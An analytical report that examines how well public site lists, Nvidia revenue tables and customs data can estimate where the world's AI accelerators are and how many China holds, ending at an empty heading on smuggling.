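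These shipment figures may come from different sources than Epoch AI's, so a disagreement between the two could still be informative. But it would be simpler to compare the numbers of servers directly, without converting them to energy and back. Estimates based on use are no better for this purpose, because how much people use AI is a poor guide to how many chips exist. Mytton, in *AI data center energy in 2026*, criticises the many public estimates that multiplied one query's energy use by user growth.

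Metered electricity would provide evidence independent of shipment data, but most meters don't separate AI from other computing. The Berkeley laboratory estimated that US data centres used 176 TWh in 2023, an average of about 20 GW. Epoch AI put the power use of US AI data centres at around 5 GW in late 2025. If meters showed US data centres using 25 GW in total, and ordinary computing used 20 GW of that, give or take 10%, AI would account for 3 to 7 GW. That range is wider than the factor of 1.4 either way that Epoch AI gives for most single sites.

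## How much of the world's stock do the public lists of sites cover?

Adding up the estimates for individual sites gives a total for the known sites only. To estimate the stock of a country or the world from that total, we also need to know how much the list leaves out. Two public lists are intended to cover the whole world: a 2025 dataset of GPU clusters, and the database of AI data centres that has since replaced it.

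### The GPU clusters dataset

Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, listed about 500 systems from 2019 to early 2025. They ran automated Google searches for phrases such as "AI supercomputer" and "GPU cluster" in consecutive 12-day windows, and searched year by year for each country ("Albania AI supercomputer"). The searches returned over 20,000 web pages. A language model extracted the name and chip count of every system mentioned, which gave about 2,500 candidates for the researchers to check by hand. They added systems from existing lists and from reports on the training of AI models, and two Chinese-language analysts searched separately for systems in China.

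A system qualified if it had at least 1% of the performance of the world's largest AI supercomputer when it began operating. By March 2025 the threshold was about 2,000 H100e. The full file had 825 entries, but each country's share was based on the 470 left after removing planned systems, likely duplicates and doubtful cases.

They estimated the list's coverage in four ways:

| What the list was compared with | Coverage | Range within the comparison |
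|---|---|---|
| Estimates of chips produced before 2025 | 9–13% | 20–37% of H100s and H200s, under 4% of TPUs |
| Reports of the chips that eight companies owned | 14–16% | 43% for Meta, 5% for Google, none for Apple or Tencent |
| An estimate of China's total capacity by IDC, a market-research firm | 10–20% | 10% in 2023, 20% in 2024 |
| The 25 largest known training runs | About half | Confirmed for only a third |

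Pilz and colleagues concluded from these comparisons that they had found 10–20% of the capacity that met their definition. Later sales data support this estimate. The listed systems totaled a little over 1 million H100e in March 2025, and Epoch AI's estimates imply that chipmakers had sold nearly 7 million by the end of 2024, so coverage was around 16%.

About 75% of the capacity on the list was in the United States and 15% was in China. The authors warn that adding a single system can change the distribution noticeably. Without Colossus 1, which had more than a fifth of the listed American capacity, the US share would have been 70%. China's share had reached about 40% at the start of 2022, but the authors weren't sure whether that was real or a result of which systems they happened to find.

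China's position also depends on the precision used to measure capacity. The listed Chinese systems had 21% of the American capacity in 16-bit operations per second, the measure behind the 75% and 15%. They had 13% in H100e, which the authors calculated from the lowest precision each chip supports.

Epoch AI, which hosts the dataset, now calls it deprecated and sends readers to its newer database. In the public version of the old dataset, Epoch AI removed the names of the Chinese systems and rounded their specifications to one significant figure, which can change a number by up to a third.

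### Its successor, and why coverage is so uncertain

The newer database, AI Data Centers, began in November 2025 with 13 American sites, which held about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100e then delivered worldwide. Cottier (2026), in *Largest AI Data Center*, put the database's coverage at 26% on 31 March 2026. Coverage had reached 44% by mid-September, with 86 sites, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. By late November the database had 99 sites with 15.7 GW of IT power, and on 3 December Epoch AI estimated its coverage at 46%, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%.

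That interval is so wide that, even if the capacity of the listed sites were known exactly, the world total calculated from one end would be 2.6 times the total calculated from the other.

Most of this width must come from errors that many sites share and from the estimate of the world's stock, because independent errors at individual sites would largely cancel out. For example, if the list had 99 sites of equal size, and each estimate had an 80% chance of being within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, with independent errors, the total would probably be within about 5% of the true value.

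The estimates for different sites share several assumptions. For instance, if Epoch AI overestimates the power that network equipment uses, it will underestimate the number of chips at every site where it calculates that number from power. If companies take longer to install new chips than the one quarter that Epoch AI assumes, its estimates for many recent sites will be too high.

Estimated coverage also depends on the delay assumed between sale and operation. For his March figure, Cottier assumed three months and compared 5.2 million H100e at listed sites with the 20.2 million sold by the end of 2025. A six-month delay would mean about 16 million were running, which would raise coverage to 32%.

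The list's total and the world total aren't fully independent either, because Epoch AI counts SpaceXAI's chips from its sites. An overestimate of Colossus 2 would inflate both. Epoch AI avoids the reverse problem by using only the independent parts of its ownership data when it infers which chips a site has.

Changes in coverage are easier to estimate than coverage itself, because two estimates made a few months apart share most of their errors. Coverage rose by only two percentage points between mid-September and early December, even though Epoch AI added 13 sites before the end of November. Presumably the world's stock was growing almost as fast as the stock at the listed sites.

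### Can a partial list give a country's share?

Suppose a list covers a fraction $c$ of the world's capacity, and a fraction $s$ of the listed capacity is in the United States. If none of the missing capacity is American, the true US share is $cs$. If all of it is American, the share is higher by the whole of the missing part:

$$cs \le \text{US share} \le cs + (1 - c)$$

With 15% coverage and 75% of the listed capacity in the United States, the true US share could be anywhere from 11% to 96%. So without further assumptions, the GPU clusters dataset doesn't show that most of the world's AI computing capacity is in the United States.

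In Epoch AI's data from June 2026, the United States had 91% of the listed capacity at the end of March and China had under 3%, compared with 75% and 15% on the older list. Listed sites outside the United States had about 450,000 of the roughly 5 million H100e, with 280,000 at DayOne's Nusajaya campus in Malaysia, 130,000 at an Alibaba site in Zhangbei, China, and 40,000 at an Oracle site in Batam, Indonesia. Most of the change in shares is probably because Epoch AI started the database with large American sites. The listed sites covered 26% of the world's stock, so the true US share could still be anywhere from 24% to 98%.

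Narrowing these bounds requires an assumption about how coverage differs between countries. If $L_i$ is country $i$'s share of the list and $c_i$ is the fraction of that country's capacity that the list includes, its true share is

$$S_i = \frac{L_i / c_i}{\sum_j L_j / c_j}$$

This equals the listed share for every country only if coverage is the same everywhere. There are several reasons to expect that it isn't.

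Pilz and colleagues searched mostly in English, with extra work in Chinese, and acknowledge that they may have missed systems announced in other languages. They could easily have overlooked a Korean or Saudi system that only the local press covered.

Companies that sell or rent out Nvidia and AMD chips have a reason to advertise large systems, but Google had little reason to describe data centres full of TPUs for its own use. Governments are usually more open than companies, so the older list probably covers government supercomputers much better than private ones. That would exaggerate the share of any country where the state owns much of the computing capacity.

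Both lists concentrate on large systems, and companies may announce only their largest ones. Epoch AI warns that data centres under 100 MW, which it often misses, could add up to a significant amount. A 50 MW site filled with B200s would have about 60,000 H100e, more than all the European Union systems on the older list combined. A country with many medium-sized sites could therefore appear to have almost no accelerators. To make its newer list more balanced, Epoch AI accepts smaller sites abroad than in the United States, so countries' shares of that list depend partly on its inclusion rules.

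Secrecy makes the lists less complete. US sanctions often followed announcements of Chinese supercomputers, and owners of smuggled chips have an obvious reason to keep quiet. ByteDance reportedly had about 310,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips at the end of 2024, but the older list included only 8,000 of them. The newer list also has few Chinese sites. Globaia's *The Build-out*, a visualisation of Epoch AI's data, notes that only three of 86 sites were Chinese and attributes this to the limits of what open sources can verify.

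The public lists miss small foreign sites, which makes the US share look too high. They also miss most of Google's and Amazon's chips, which probably makes it look too low, since both companies have many of their data centres in the United States.

Pilz and colleagues nevertheless believe that their distribution is broadly representative. Their main evidence is that the list covered 10–20% of Chinese capacity as estimated by IDC, about the same share as they estimate for the world. The low figures for ByteDance and Tencent don't necessarily contradict this, because the list gives the total performance of many Chinese systems but not their chip types. But IDC's figure is itself an estimate, and it includes some capacity outside the list's definition. Pilz and colleagues found no reliable totals for any other country, so they couldn't check how capacity is distributed across the rest of the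 world.

The next table shows how much this matters. All rows start from listed shares of 75% for the United States, 15% for China and 10% for everyone else, but use different assumed levels of coverage. In every row, coverage of the whole world is within the authors' estimate of 10% to 20%.

| Coverage of US, China, others | True US share | True Chinese share | True share of others |
|---|---|---|---|
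| 15%, 15%, 15% | 75% | 15% | 10% |
| 20%, 10%, 15% | 63% | 25% | 11% |
| 10%, 20%, 15% | 84% | 8% | 7% |
| 15%, 15%, 5% | 63% | 13% | 25% |

The US share is fairly stable because it is so large. For it to fall below half, the list would have to cover the rest of the world less than a third as well as it covers the United States. If coverage was 15% for both the United States and China, it would have to be below 2.5% everywhere else. That seems unlikely, because the researchers searched for every country by name. It is therefore reasonable to conclude that most of the world's stock was in the United States in early 2025, but the 75% figure could easily be wrong by ten percentage points in either direction. The smaller shares are much less reliable, with China's varying threefold in the table.

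### How 75% became a fact about the world

Pilz and colleagues wrote in their abstract that the United States had about 75% of total performance "in our dataset". In their conclusion, they left out that qualification and wrote that the United States had approximately 75% of "global AI supercomputer performance".

Other writers have repeated the claim in that form. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), a report from an American think tank, states that "Roughly 75% of the world's AI compute is deployed in the United States". It uses this to argue that manufacturing capacity used on chips for China would otherwise serve American customers. The argument has other support, including large American order backlogs, so it doesn't depend on the exact share. But if the 75% comes from the 2025 dataset, it was a year out of date. More than half of the chips in existence by March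 2026 were sold after that dataset closed.

Visuals for Humans' *Compute Power by Geography* analyses a later version of the dataset and says that the United States "holds" 77.6% of global 16-bit capacity. That version lists 786 clusters, 482 of them with a confirmed location and performance. The dataset's coverage is too low to support a figure given to a tenth of a percentage point. "Holds" also suggests ownership, but the dataset assigns systems to countries by location.

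### The 79 million H100e that didn't exist

*The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025*, a country ranking by the data-centre company TRG Datacenters, contains a more serious error. It uses 746 clusters from Epoch AI's dataset and lists 39.7 million H100e for the United States and 23.1 million for the United Arab Emirates. Its total for the top ten countries is 79 million, about five times what Epoch AI believed chipmakers had delivered worldwide by late 2025.

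The ranking almost certainly counts planned sites as if they existed. According to its documentation, Epoch AI's dataset includes clusters marked "Planned", which users can hide. Pilz and colleagues left out 113 of these when they calculated country shares. Including them makes a big difference because the planned systems in the original dataset would have used 920,000 H100s, more than the 830,000 H100s and H200s in the systems already operating.

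TRG's own figures support this explanation. Dividing each country's capacity by the number of chips that TRG reports gives the following results.

| Country | Clusters | Capacity (H100e) | Chips | H100e per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 8 | 23.1 million | 188,000 | 123 |
| Saudi Arabia | 9 | 7.2 million | 54,000 | 133 |
| France | 18 | 2.4 million | 989,000 | 2.4 |
| India | 8 | 1.2 million | 493,000 | 2.4 |
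| China | 230 | 0.4 million | 629,000 | 0.6 |

A Blackwell chip counts as about 2.5 H100e, and no chip on sale in 2025 came close to 123. The most likely explanation is that the largest Emirati and Saudi projects had announced a power capacity but not a number of chips, and someone calculated H100e from the power capacity.

The average Emirati cluster in the ranking would have 2.9 million H100e, about twice the capacity of Colossus 2, the largest site Epoch AI knew of in late November 2026. Stargate UAE, the best-known Emirati project, had no working capacity in November 2025, according to Epoch AI's satellite-based data. In June 2026 Epoch AI expected it to open that December with 250,000 H100e and to reach 2 million in 2028. Even that would be less than a tenth of TRG's figure for the country.

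The French and Indian totals look implausible, although the ratios look plausible. The totals imply that France alone had 2.4 million H100e in 2025, but Pilz and colleagues found operating systems with a total of only 50,000 in the whole European Union in March of that year. Even allowing for low coverage and a year of growth, most of the French figure must be planned capacity.

Counting plans also changes the order of the countries, raising those whose developers announce very large projects early and lowering those that say little about their plans. China was second among the systems in operation in the original dataset, but it is seventh in TRG's ranking, with 0.5% of the ten-country total.

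The ranking spread widely anyway. Digital Journal's *How the future might look* reprinted the figures as the countries' computing power in 2025. Voronoi, a site for data charts, says the ten countries "collectively operate" 496 clusters equivalent to 79 million H100s. Comparing the figures with total world sales of accelerators would have revealed the error.

Epoch AI's newer database makes this mistake harder to make because it gives each site's capacity at specific dates. It also includes planned sites only if construction has started and they have a significant chance of completion. But adding up the final capacity of every site would still give a total for several years in the future.

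### Supercomputer rankings and cloud regions

TOP500 has ranked the world's fastest supercomputers since 1993. Its entries are often detailed enough to work out how many accelerators a machine has. Pilz and colleagues divided the number of accelerator cores in each entry by the number of cores per chip, and checked the method on machines whose chip counts they already knew.

Owners enter TOP500 voluntarily, and they have to run a benchmark that occupies the whole machine. A cloud company could use that time to earn money or train a model, and it may not want competitors to know what it has. Chinese owners stopped submitting systems in 2022, presumably to avoid scrutiny and sanctions. The list therefore covers public research machines best, and these are a shrinking part of the total. In the GPU clusters dataset, the public sector's share of capacity fell from about 60% in 2019 to 15% in 2025.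 El Capitan, the largest public system in that dataset, had only 22% of the performance of Colossus 1.

Another problem is that TOP500's benchmark uses 64-bit arithmetic, while AI models mostly use 16 bits or fewer. Microsoft's Eagle is only about 27% faster than Japan's Fugaku on the benchmark but almost seven times as fast in 8-bit arithmetic, because Eagle has GPUs and Fugaku doesn't. A country's share of TOP500 performance can therefore differ greatly from its share of accelerators, even if every owner takes part.

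Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, and later the OECD, instead counted public cloud regions that offer accelerators. A cloud region is a group of data centres in one area from which a company such as Amazon or Microsoft rents out computing. Cloud companies tell customers which chips they can rent in each region, so researchers can check many countries in the same way without relying on news stories or satellite images. These listings are good evidence that a country has at least some accelerators, and they can show whether the chips are recent models.

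The number of cloud regions with accelerators in a country is almost no guide to how many accelerators are there. A region with 100 H100s counts the same as one with 100,000, so a country with two regions could easily have more chips than a country with ten. The count also leaves out accelerators that companies keep for their own use, such as the TPUs behind Google Search, and those in university and government machines. A country with a count of zero may therefore still have many accelerators.

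## Can company accounts and customs records place chips in a country?

Company accounts and customs records are more complete than lists of sites, which include only the sites that someone noticed, because a chipmaker has to report all of its revenue and an importer has to declare its goods. But nobody collects these records to locate accelerators, and the country recorded is often not the one where the chips run.

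### Nvidia's revenue by country

A chipmaker can assign a sale to the country where the customer receives the invoice, where the hardware goes, or where the customer has its headquarters. Until 2025 Nvidia used the billing location. In the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, it billed $23.7 billion to Singapore, or 18% of its revenue, according to Voronoi. But shipments there made up less than 2% of revenue, or at most $2.6 billion, because customers mainly used Singapore to centralise their invoicing. Using the billing figure to locate chips would have overstated Singapore's share by a factor of at least nine.

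In the quarter that ended in October 2025, Nvidia switched to assigning revenue to countries by the location of the customer's headquarters. Its latest annual report, filed in February 2026, applies this method to earlier years too, according to Nvidia's *Segment Information*. The table compares revenue under the two methods, in billions of dollars.

| Country | Year to January 2025, by billing location | Same year, by headquarters | Year to January 2026, by headquarters |
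|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 61.3 | 77.5 | 149.6 |
| Singapore | 23.7 | In "Other" | In "Other" |
| Taiwan | 20.6 | 23.6 | 42.3 |
| China and Hong Kong | 17.1 | 25.0 | 19.7 |
| Other | 7.9 | 4.4 | 4.3 |

More than half of the rise in the US share, from 47% in the old figures to 69% in the new ones a year later, comes from the change of method. Revenue attributed to China for the year to January 2025 is 46% higher by headquarters than by billing location, presumably because some Chinese companies received their invoices abroad. Their chips could have been in China, in a Chinese company's data centre in Malaysia, or in servers that a Chinese manufacturer such as Lenovo sold to someone else. All of these figures also include gaming chips.

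The headquarters figures are better evidence of who buys from Nvidia than of where the chips are. American hyperscalers build data centres in many countries, and American server makers such as Dell and Super Micro sell to foreign customers. One unnamed direct customer, the largest, accounted for 22% of Nvidia's revenue in the year to January 2026, or about $47.5 billion. That is more than Nvidia received from all Taiwanese companies, so this customer must be in the American row. If it is a server maker, we can learn almost nothing from its headquarters about where its purchases ended up.

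The Taiwanese row has the opposite problem, because many of Nvidia's Taiwanese customers build servers for companies elsewhere. Nvidia estimates that 76% of its data-centre revenue from these customers was attributable to end customers in the United States and Europe, but it doesn't give separate figures for the two. If all of the Taiwanese revenue was for data centres and the whole 76% was American, the US share would rise from 69% to 84%, though that share would still be based on who owns the chips rather than where they are.

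### Sovereign AI

Nvidia's executives also give a figure for "sovereign AI", meaning sales for projects in which a country builds AI capacity on its own infrastructure. In August 2025 Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, expected more than $20 billion in sovereign AI revenue for the fiscal year that ended in January 2026. The revenue tables in the annual accounts don't list it separately, but they show that customers based outside the United States, Taiwan and China brought in only $4.3 billion. If Kress's forecast was right, at least $15 billion of the sovereign total came through companies based in those three places, probably mostly server makers. Nvidia's geographic table would therefore miss most of the foreign purchases in the sovereign figure.

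A government that pays for its own AI capacity usually wants the machines on its own territory, so the chips in Nvidia's sovereign category are probably in the customer's country. This makes the category better evidence of location than a customer's headquarters. However, Nvidia doesn't divide the total by country, and it is unclear which customers qualify. A neocloud with a government contract could count as sovereign or as an ordinary cloud company. The total suggests that a substantial amount of hardware went to countries other than the United States and China, but it doesn't show how much went to any one of them, such as France or Japan.

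### Customs codes

Customs services classify goods under the Harmonized System (HS), an international list of product codes. Nvidia classifies its AI servers under 8471.50 and its accelerators and graphics cards under 8473.30, according to Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366% chip shipment surge to Malaysia*. The Federal Reserve's *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom* adds a third code, 8471.80, which covers other computer units.

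None of these codes is specific to AI. An ordinary web server can be declared under the same code as a server with eight H100s, and 8473.30 covers computer parts of many kinds. The Federal Reserve warns that totals for the three codes may therefore overstate trade in AI hardware, and may also understate it because some AI products have other codes. Taiwan's trade agency publishes only the broader headings, so its figures for 8471 combine AI servers with laptops and tablets.

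The United States uses more detailed, ten-digit codes. In *Trade in AI-Related Products*, Waugh used a language model to sort these codes and found that AI-related products made up 23% of US imports in 2025. But that category covers everything used to build and run AI infrastructure, so it can't provide a count of accelerators either.

World imports under the three codes averaged about $23 billion a month in 2022, before the AI boom, and $46 billion a month from January to July 2025, according to the Federal Reserve's monthly data. If trade in ordinary equipment stayed at its 2022 level, it made up half of the 2025 total. Subtracting each country's 2022 monthly average from its 2025 average gives a rough estimate of where the extra hardware went.

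| Importer | Imports, January–July 2025 | Share of world imports | Share of the increase over 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $130 billion | 40% | 52% |
| China and Hong Kong | $80 billion | 25% | 26% |
| European Union | $26 billion | 8% | 6% |
| Mexico | $21 billion | 6% | 7% |

These shares would be a poor estimate of where accelerators are. In March 2025, China and Hong Kong together imported $18.7 billion of goods under these codes, while the United States imported $18.1 billion. China assembles many of the world's computers, so it imports large quantities of parts that it then exports in finished products. Hardware that enters Hong Kong and then crosses to the mainland can also be counted twice.

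Mexico's share is misleading in a similar way. Its factories assemble imported parts into servers, and in the second quarter of 2025 about 82% of its exports under the three codes went to the United States. Waugh also found that Mexico is both a key source of American imports of AI-related products and a key destination for American exports of them. An accelerator could therefore enter the United States on a circuit board, go to Mexico for assembly and return inside a server, which would add it to US imports twice. Counting only imports would suggest that Mexico had received more of the new hardware than the European Union. Subtracting exports would help, but a finished server is worth more than its imported parts, so the import and export values wouldn't cancel even if both were exact.

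### Following chips out of Taiwan

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by starting where the chips are made. According to 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, and Epoch AI's customs-based estimates rely on this. The chips are therefore first exported from one place, though researchers still have to follow them through the countries that assemble servers. Starting with Taiwan is awkward because the UN's trade statistics don't list it separately. According to World Trade Atlas, an unsigned website, its own data include Taiwan in "Other Asia". The Federal Reserve used Taiwan's national statistics for part of its analysis.

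Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs data that 72% of the computing capacity added since 2022 ended up in the United States. 何 reported a share of 78% for the first half of 2026.

The 72% is well above the 52% in the table. The periods differ, but most of the gap probably comes from ordinary equipment and repeated border crossings, which the simple subtraction doesn't remove. The 72% is much closer to the 75% that Pilz and colleagues found in their list of GPU clusters. Gaps in that list are a separate source of error from the misleading codes and re-exports in customs records, so the similar results make it more likely that the true American share is around three-quarters, at least for the period up to 2025.

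### Taiwan's exports to Malaysia

Malaysia is a harder case because chips that arrive there could stay, go into servers for export, or continue to China. Tom's Hardware reported that Taiwan exported $1.87 billion of computer systems to Malaysia in March 2025, up from $402 million in March 2024 and $3.4 million in March 2023. TrendForce's *Malaysia’s April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025) put the March 2025 figure 28% higher, at $2.40 billion, although both reports cite Taiwan's trade agency. TrendForce also gave totals of $6.45 billion for January to April 2025 and $4.88 billion for all of 2024, which it took from a news site that cited a social media post. The post called the goods "GPUs", but if its figures came from the agency's broad headings, they also included other computers.

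There are several plausible explanations for the surge:

- **New data centres.** Global technology companies were building in Malaysia. Alibaba Cloud opened its third data centre there in July 2025, and Tom's Hardware cites reports that Chinese clients are the main customers of Malaysian cloud data centres.
- **A deadline.** A US rule on AI chip exports was due to take effect on 15 May 2025, so buyers had a reason to order early.
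- **Server assembly.** The Taiwanese company Wiwynn has made server racks in Johor since 2023. Super Micro began shipping from new capacity there at the end of 2024, with a monthly output of up to 5,000 racks, according to TrendForce (2025).
- **Smuggling.** Exports from Taiwan took off in December 2023, shortly after the United States tightened its controls on sales to China.

The assembly plants are large enough that they could account for a significant share of the imports. At about $3 million for a rack of 72 Blackwells, the $2.74 billion recorded for April would buy around 900 racks, less than a fifth of Super Micro's monthly capacity. Most of the racks it makes may be for ordinary servers, but its capacity is still large enough that imports can't be treated as chips installed in Malaysia. The explanations can all be partly true. National totals can't show how much each one contributes,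 because they don't identify buyers such as Megaspeed, which imported $4.6 billion of chips and whose ownership C4ADS (2026) investigated.

### From dollars to chips

To convert the value of imported servers into a number of accelerators, analysts need the AI share of the imports and the server's value per accelerator:

$$N = \frac{V \times a}{p}$$

Here $V$ is the value of the imports, $a$ is the fraction that was AI servers, and $p$ is the price of a server divided by the number of accelerators in it. Using the price of the chip alone would overestimate the number of chips, because importers declare the value of the whole server.

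Suppose that between 50% and 95% of the $6.45 billion in goods that Taiwan reportedly exported to Malaysia in four months was AI servers, and that the servers cost $30,000 per Hopper chip or $50,000 per Blackwell chip. These assumptions are illustrative, though the Blackwell price is close to published estimates for complete racks.

| AI share of imports | If all were Hoppers | If all were Blackwells |
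|---|---|---|
| 50% | 108,000 chips (108,000 H100e) | 65,000 chips (161,000 H100e) |
| 95% | 204,000 chips (204,000 H100e) | 123,000 chips (306,000 H100e) |

The result ranges from 65,000 to 204,000 chips, and from 108,000 to 306,000 H100e in computing capacity. Blackwells cost more per chip but less per H100e, so assuming a larger share of them lowers the chip count but raises the computing capacity. Including cheap, slow chips would widen the range further. In Epoch AI's customs-based data, China has about 18% of the world's accelerators by number but only about 10% by computing capacity.

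Better records would narrow this range. If customs data give the number of units, the average price per unit can indicate what a shipment contains, because an eight-GPU server costs hundreds of times as much as a cheap laptop. But the calculation would still only estimate how many chips entered Malaysia, and the number that stayed could be far lower.

### Mirror statistics

Most international shipments appear in two sets of records, once as the seller's export and once as the buyer's import. Comparing the two is called mirror statistics. If an exporter disguises a shipment but the importer declares it accurately, the records will disagree.

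Export and import records often disagree for innocent reasons too. The Federal Reserve compared Taiwan's records of its exports to the United States with US records of the same trade. Its monthly figures for 2024 add up to the following totals.

| Code | Exports recorded by Taiwan | Imports recorded by the United States |
|---|---|---|
| 8471.50 | $15.9 billion | $15.9 billion |
| 8471.80 | $31.8 billion | $6.7 billion |
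| 8473.30 | $6.8 billion | $25.0 billion |
| Total | $54.5 billion | $47.6 billion |

The Taiwanese and US records for 8471.80 differ by a factor of almost five, but the totals differ by only 15%, probably because much of the hardware left Taiwan as "units" and entered the United States as "parts". The totals were within 1% of each other in 2023 and within 4% in the first seven months of 2025. The records for servers, code 8471.50, were nearly identical in 2024, but in July 2025 the United States recorded $8.9 billion and Taiwan $3.9 billion.

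This also affects how to read the Malaysian surge. If Taiwanese exporters usually declare accelerators under 8471.80, any loose accelerators sent to Malaysia would be in the much larger figure for computer systems. Taiwan's exports of computer parts to Malaysia were only $61 million in March 2025, but this would not show that few loose accelerators went there.

### The gap between Malaysia and China

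In September 2026 Epoch AI applied mirror statistics to trade between Malaysia and China. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The title's figure of $3 billion in smuggled chips would account for nearly all of the $3.2 billion gap. Juniewicz calls the pattern "consistent with" smuggling, which is weaker than saying that the records prove it.

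Smuggling would explain why the gap is in this direction. Someone evading US controls has a reason to misdescribe servers when they leave Malaysia, whose government cooperates with the United States, but less reason to do so when they enter China. But Malaysia began requiring permits for exports of high-performance American AI chips only on 14 July 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Malaysia Controls AI Chip Exports as US Targets China Smuggling* (2025). For the first eighteen months of the period, exporters had no Malaysian permit requirement to evade, though they might still have wanted to hide shipments from American investigators.

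Some innocent explanations are too small to account for the sixfold difference. Importing countries usually include freight and insurance in the value of goods and exporting countries usually don't, but this typically adds only a few per cent. Servers that left Malaysia in December and reached China in January could distort one year's figures, but not create a gap that large over two years.

Differences in classification could explain much more of the gap. If Malaysia recorded the servers as parts or as another kind of computer, most of the gap could disappear, as it does between Taiwan and the United States when the three codes are added together. The best test is to check whether Malaysia's exports to China under neighbouring codes are large enough to contain the missing $3.2 billion. If they aren't, smuggling becomes a much better explanation.

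Indirect routes are another possibility. China generally records imports by the country where the goods were made, while an exporting country records the destination it knows about. If a factory in Johor sold a server to a distributor in Singapore, which then sold it to a Chinese company, China would record an import from Malaysia and Malaysia would record an export to Singapore. This could happen with servers that need no US licence or with restricted ones, so finding the goods in Malaysia's exports to Singapore wouldn't by itself rule out smuggling.

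If the whole gap was AI servers, it would equal 64,000 Blackwells or 107,000 Hoppers at the prices used above, which is 107,000–160,000 H100e. That is about a sixth to a quarter of the central estimate for all smuggling to China through 2025 in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). The number of chips could be lower if smuggled servers cost more than this, or higher if importers declared less than they paid.

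## How many accelerators are in China?

China probably had about 1.8 million H100e on its territory at the end of 2025, and Chinese companies may have been renting another million abroad. Researchers have used almost every method to estimate how many accelerators China has, drawing on sales records, customs data, court cases, satellite images and estimates of demand. Their totals range from about 1 million to 2.8 million H100e, mostly because they count different things.

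### Adding up the parts

The most complete public breakdown comes from Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk, who added up legal imports, smuggled chips, Chinese-made chips and capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad. The total was 2.8 million H100e, with a 90% interval from 1.8 to 4.8 million.

Legal imports are the best documented part of China's stock. China bought roughly 198,000 A100s before the first US controls in October 2022. Nvidia then designed weaker chips for the Chinese market and sold about 240,000 A800s and H800s before the United States restricted those a year later. It then sold about 1.5 million H20s until April 2025. The H20 makes up three-quarters of the legal imports by number but less than half of their computing capacity, because each one equals about 0.15 H100e. Zakaria considers the H20 arguably better than an H100 at running models because of its high memory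 bandwidth, so H100e understates how useful this part of China's stock is.

Huawei made about 700,000 of the 904,000 H100e that Zakaria attributes to Chinese chipmakers, a number he takes from Epoch AI's data. Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, comes next with an estimated 470,000 chips, equivalent to only 70,500 H100e. His counts for several smaller companies stop in mid-2025.

The table compares his figures with Epoch AI's. Epoch AI estimates official Nvidia sales to China at 400,000 H100e. In its smuggling report, it doesn't give a single figure for Chinese-made chips, but it says that nearly 300,000 H100e would be about a quarter of everything China imported legally or made itself. That implies a total of about 1.1 million H100e for legal imports and domestic production.

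| Part | ChinaTalk (H100e) | ChinaTalk's 90% interval | Epoch AI (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 0.46 million | 0.40–0.57 million | 0.4 million (Nvidia only) |
| Chinese-made chips | 0.90 million | 0.56–1.10 million | About 0.7 million, by subtraction |
| Smuggled chips | 0.45 million | 0.19–1.35 million | 0.66 million |
| **Located in China** | **1.8 million** | | **About 1.8 million** |
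| Rented abroad | 1.03 million | 0.60–1.80 million | Not counted |

So the two sources agree almost exactly about how much capacity is in China. The 1.8 and 2.8 million figures differ because Zakaria estimates what Chinese companies can use, while Epoch AI counts what is in the country. Epoch AI's lowest figure, just over 5% of the world's capacity or about 1 million H100e, leaves out smuggled chips as well, which Epoch AI then included in "Other".

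The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Zakaria used Epoch AI's data for legal imports and for Huawei. He includes about 200,000 H100e from smaller Chinese chipmakers, but Epoch AI's smuggling estimate is about 200,000 higher than his, so these differences happen to cancel. Epoch AI's customs-based estimate, that about 10% of the capacity added since 2022 ended up in China, is a somewhat better check. If the same share applied at the end of 2025, China would have had about 2 million H100e.

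Zakaria's figures add up to about 4.8 million physical accelerators in China: 2 million legally imported, 2.4 million Chinese-made and just under 400,000 smuggled. These chips therefore average less than 0.4 H100e each.

Converting chip counts to H100e also introduces error. Zakaria counts 650,000 Huawei 910Cs as 499,000 H100e. If the 910C gains nothing from 8-bit arithmetic, the same chips equal only about 250,000 H100e, and the total for China falls from 1.8 million to under 1.6 million.

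ChinaTalk's interval of 1.8 to 4.8 million is probably too wide for the evidence behind it. The low ends of the intervals for its four parts add up to 1.75 million and the high ends to 4.8 million, so ChinaTalk seems to assume that all four parts are at their low ends together or at their high ends together. If the errors were independent, a 90% interval would be more like 2.2 to 4 million.

### Working backwards from demand

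The day after Zakaria's estimate, ChinaTalk published another by his colleague Nick Corvino, based on how many chips China would need for the AI work it does. He also got 2.8 million H100e, and the two say they didn't compare numbers until both had finished.

Corvino's calculation goes as follows:

1. Running models for chatbots, businesses, recommendation systems, surveillance and so on keeps about 237,000 H100e busy at any moment.
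2. Chips that serve users are busy about 55% of the time, so this work needs about 431,000 H100e.
3. Training uses about 298 million H100e-hours a year. If training clusters run for four months a year at 80% utilisation, that takes another 128,000 H100e.
4. These add up to about 558,000 H100e. Corvino assumes that only 20% of all the chips China has bought are working at a given moment, and 558,000 divided by 0.2 is 2.8 million.

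The total depends heavily on the percentage used in the last step. With 10% instead of 20%, it would be 5.6 million, and with 30% it would be 1.9 million. Corvino bases the range of 10% to 30% on conversations and on what others have proposed, and he calls the sensitivity "dire".

The calculation also seems to contain a mistake. The 558,000 already includes chips that sit idle between requests or training runs, but the 20% is supposed to be the share of chips in use at a given moment. Dividing 558,000 by 20% therefore counts the idle time twice. The chips in use are the 237,000 from the first step plus about 34,000 for training, averaged over the year. Dividing that sum by 20% gives 1.4 million H100e, about half of Corvino's total.

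The match between the two ChinaTalk articles is therefore weak support for 2.8 million. The 1.4 million estimate is also uncertain, because several of its inputs are guesses. Corvino says he is least confident about his figure of 45,000 H100e for surveillance, military and industrial uses.

### Smuggling, from the export side

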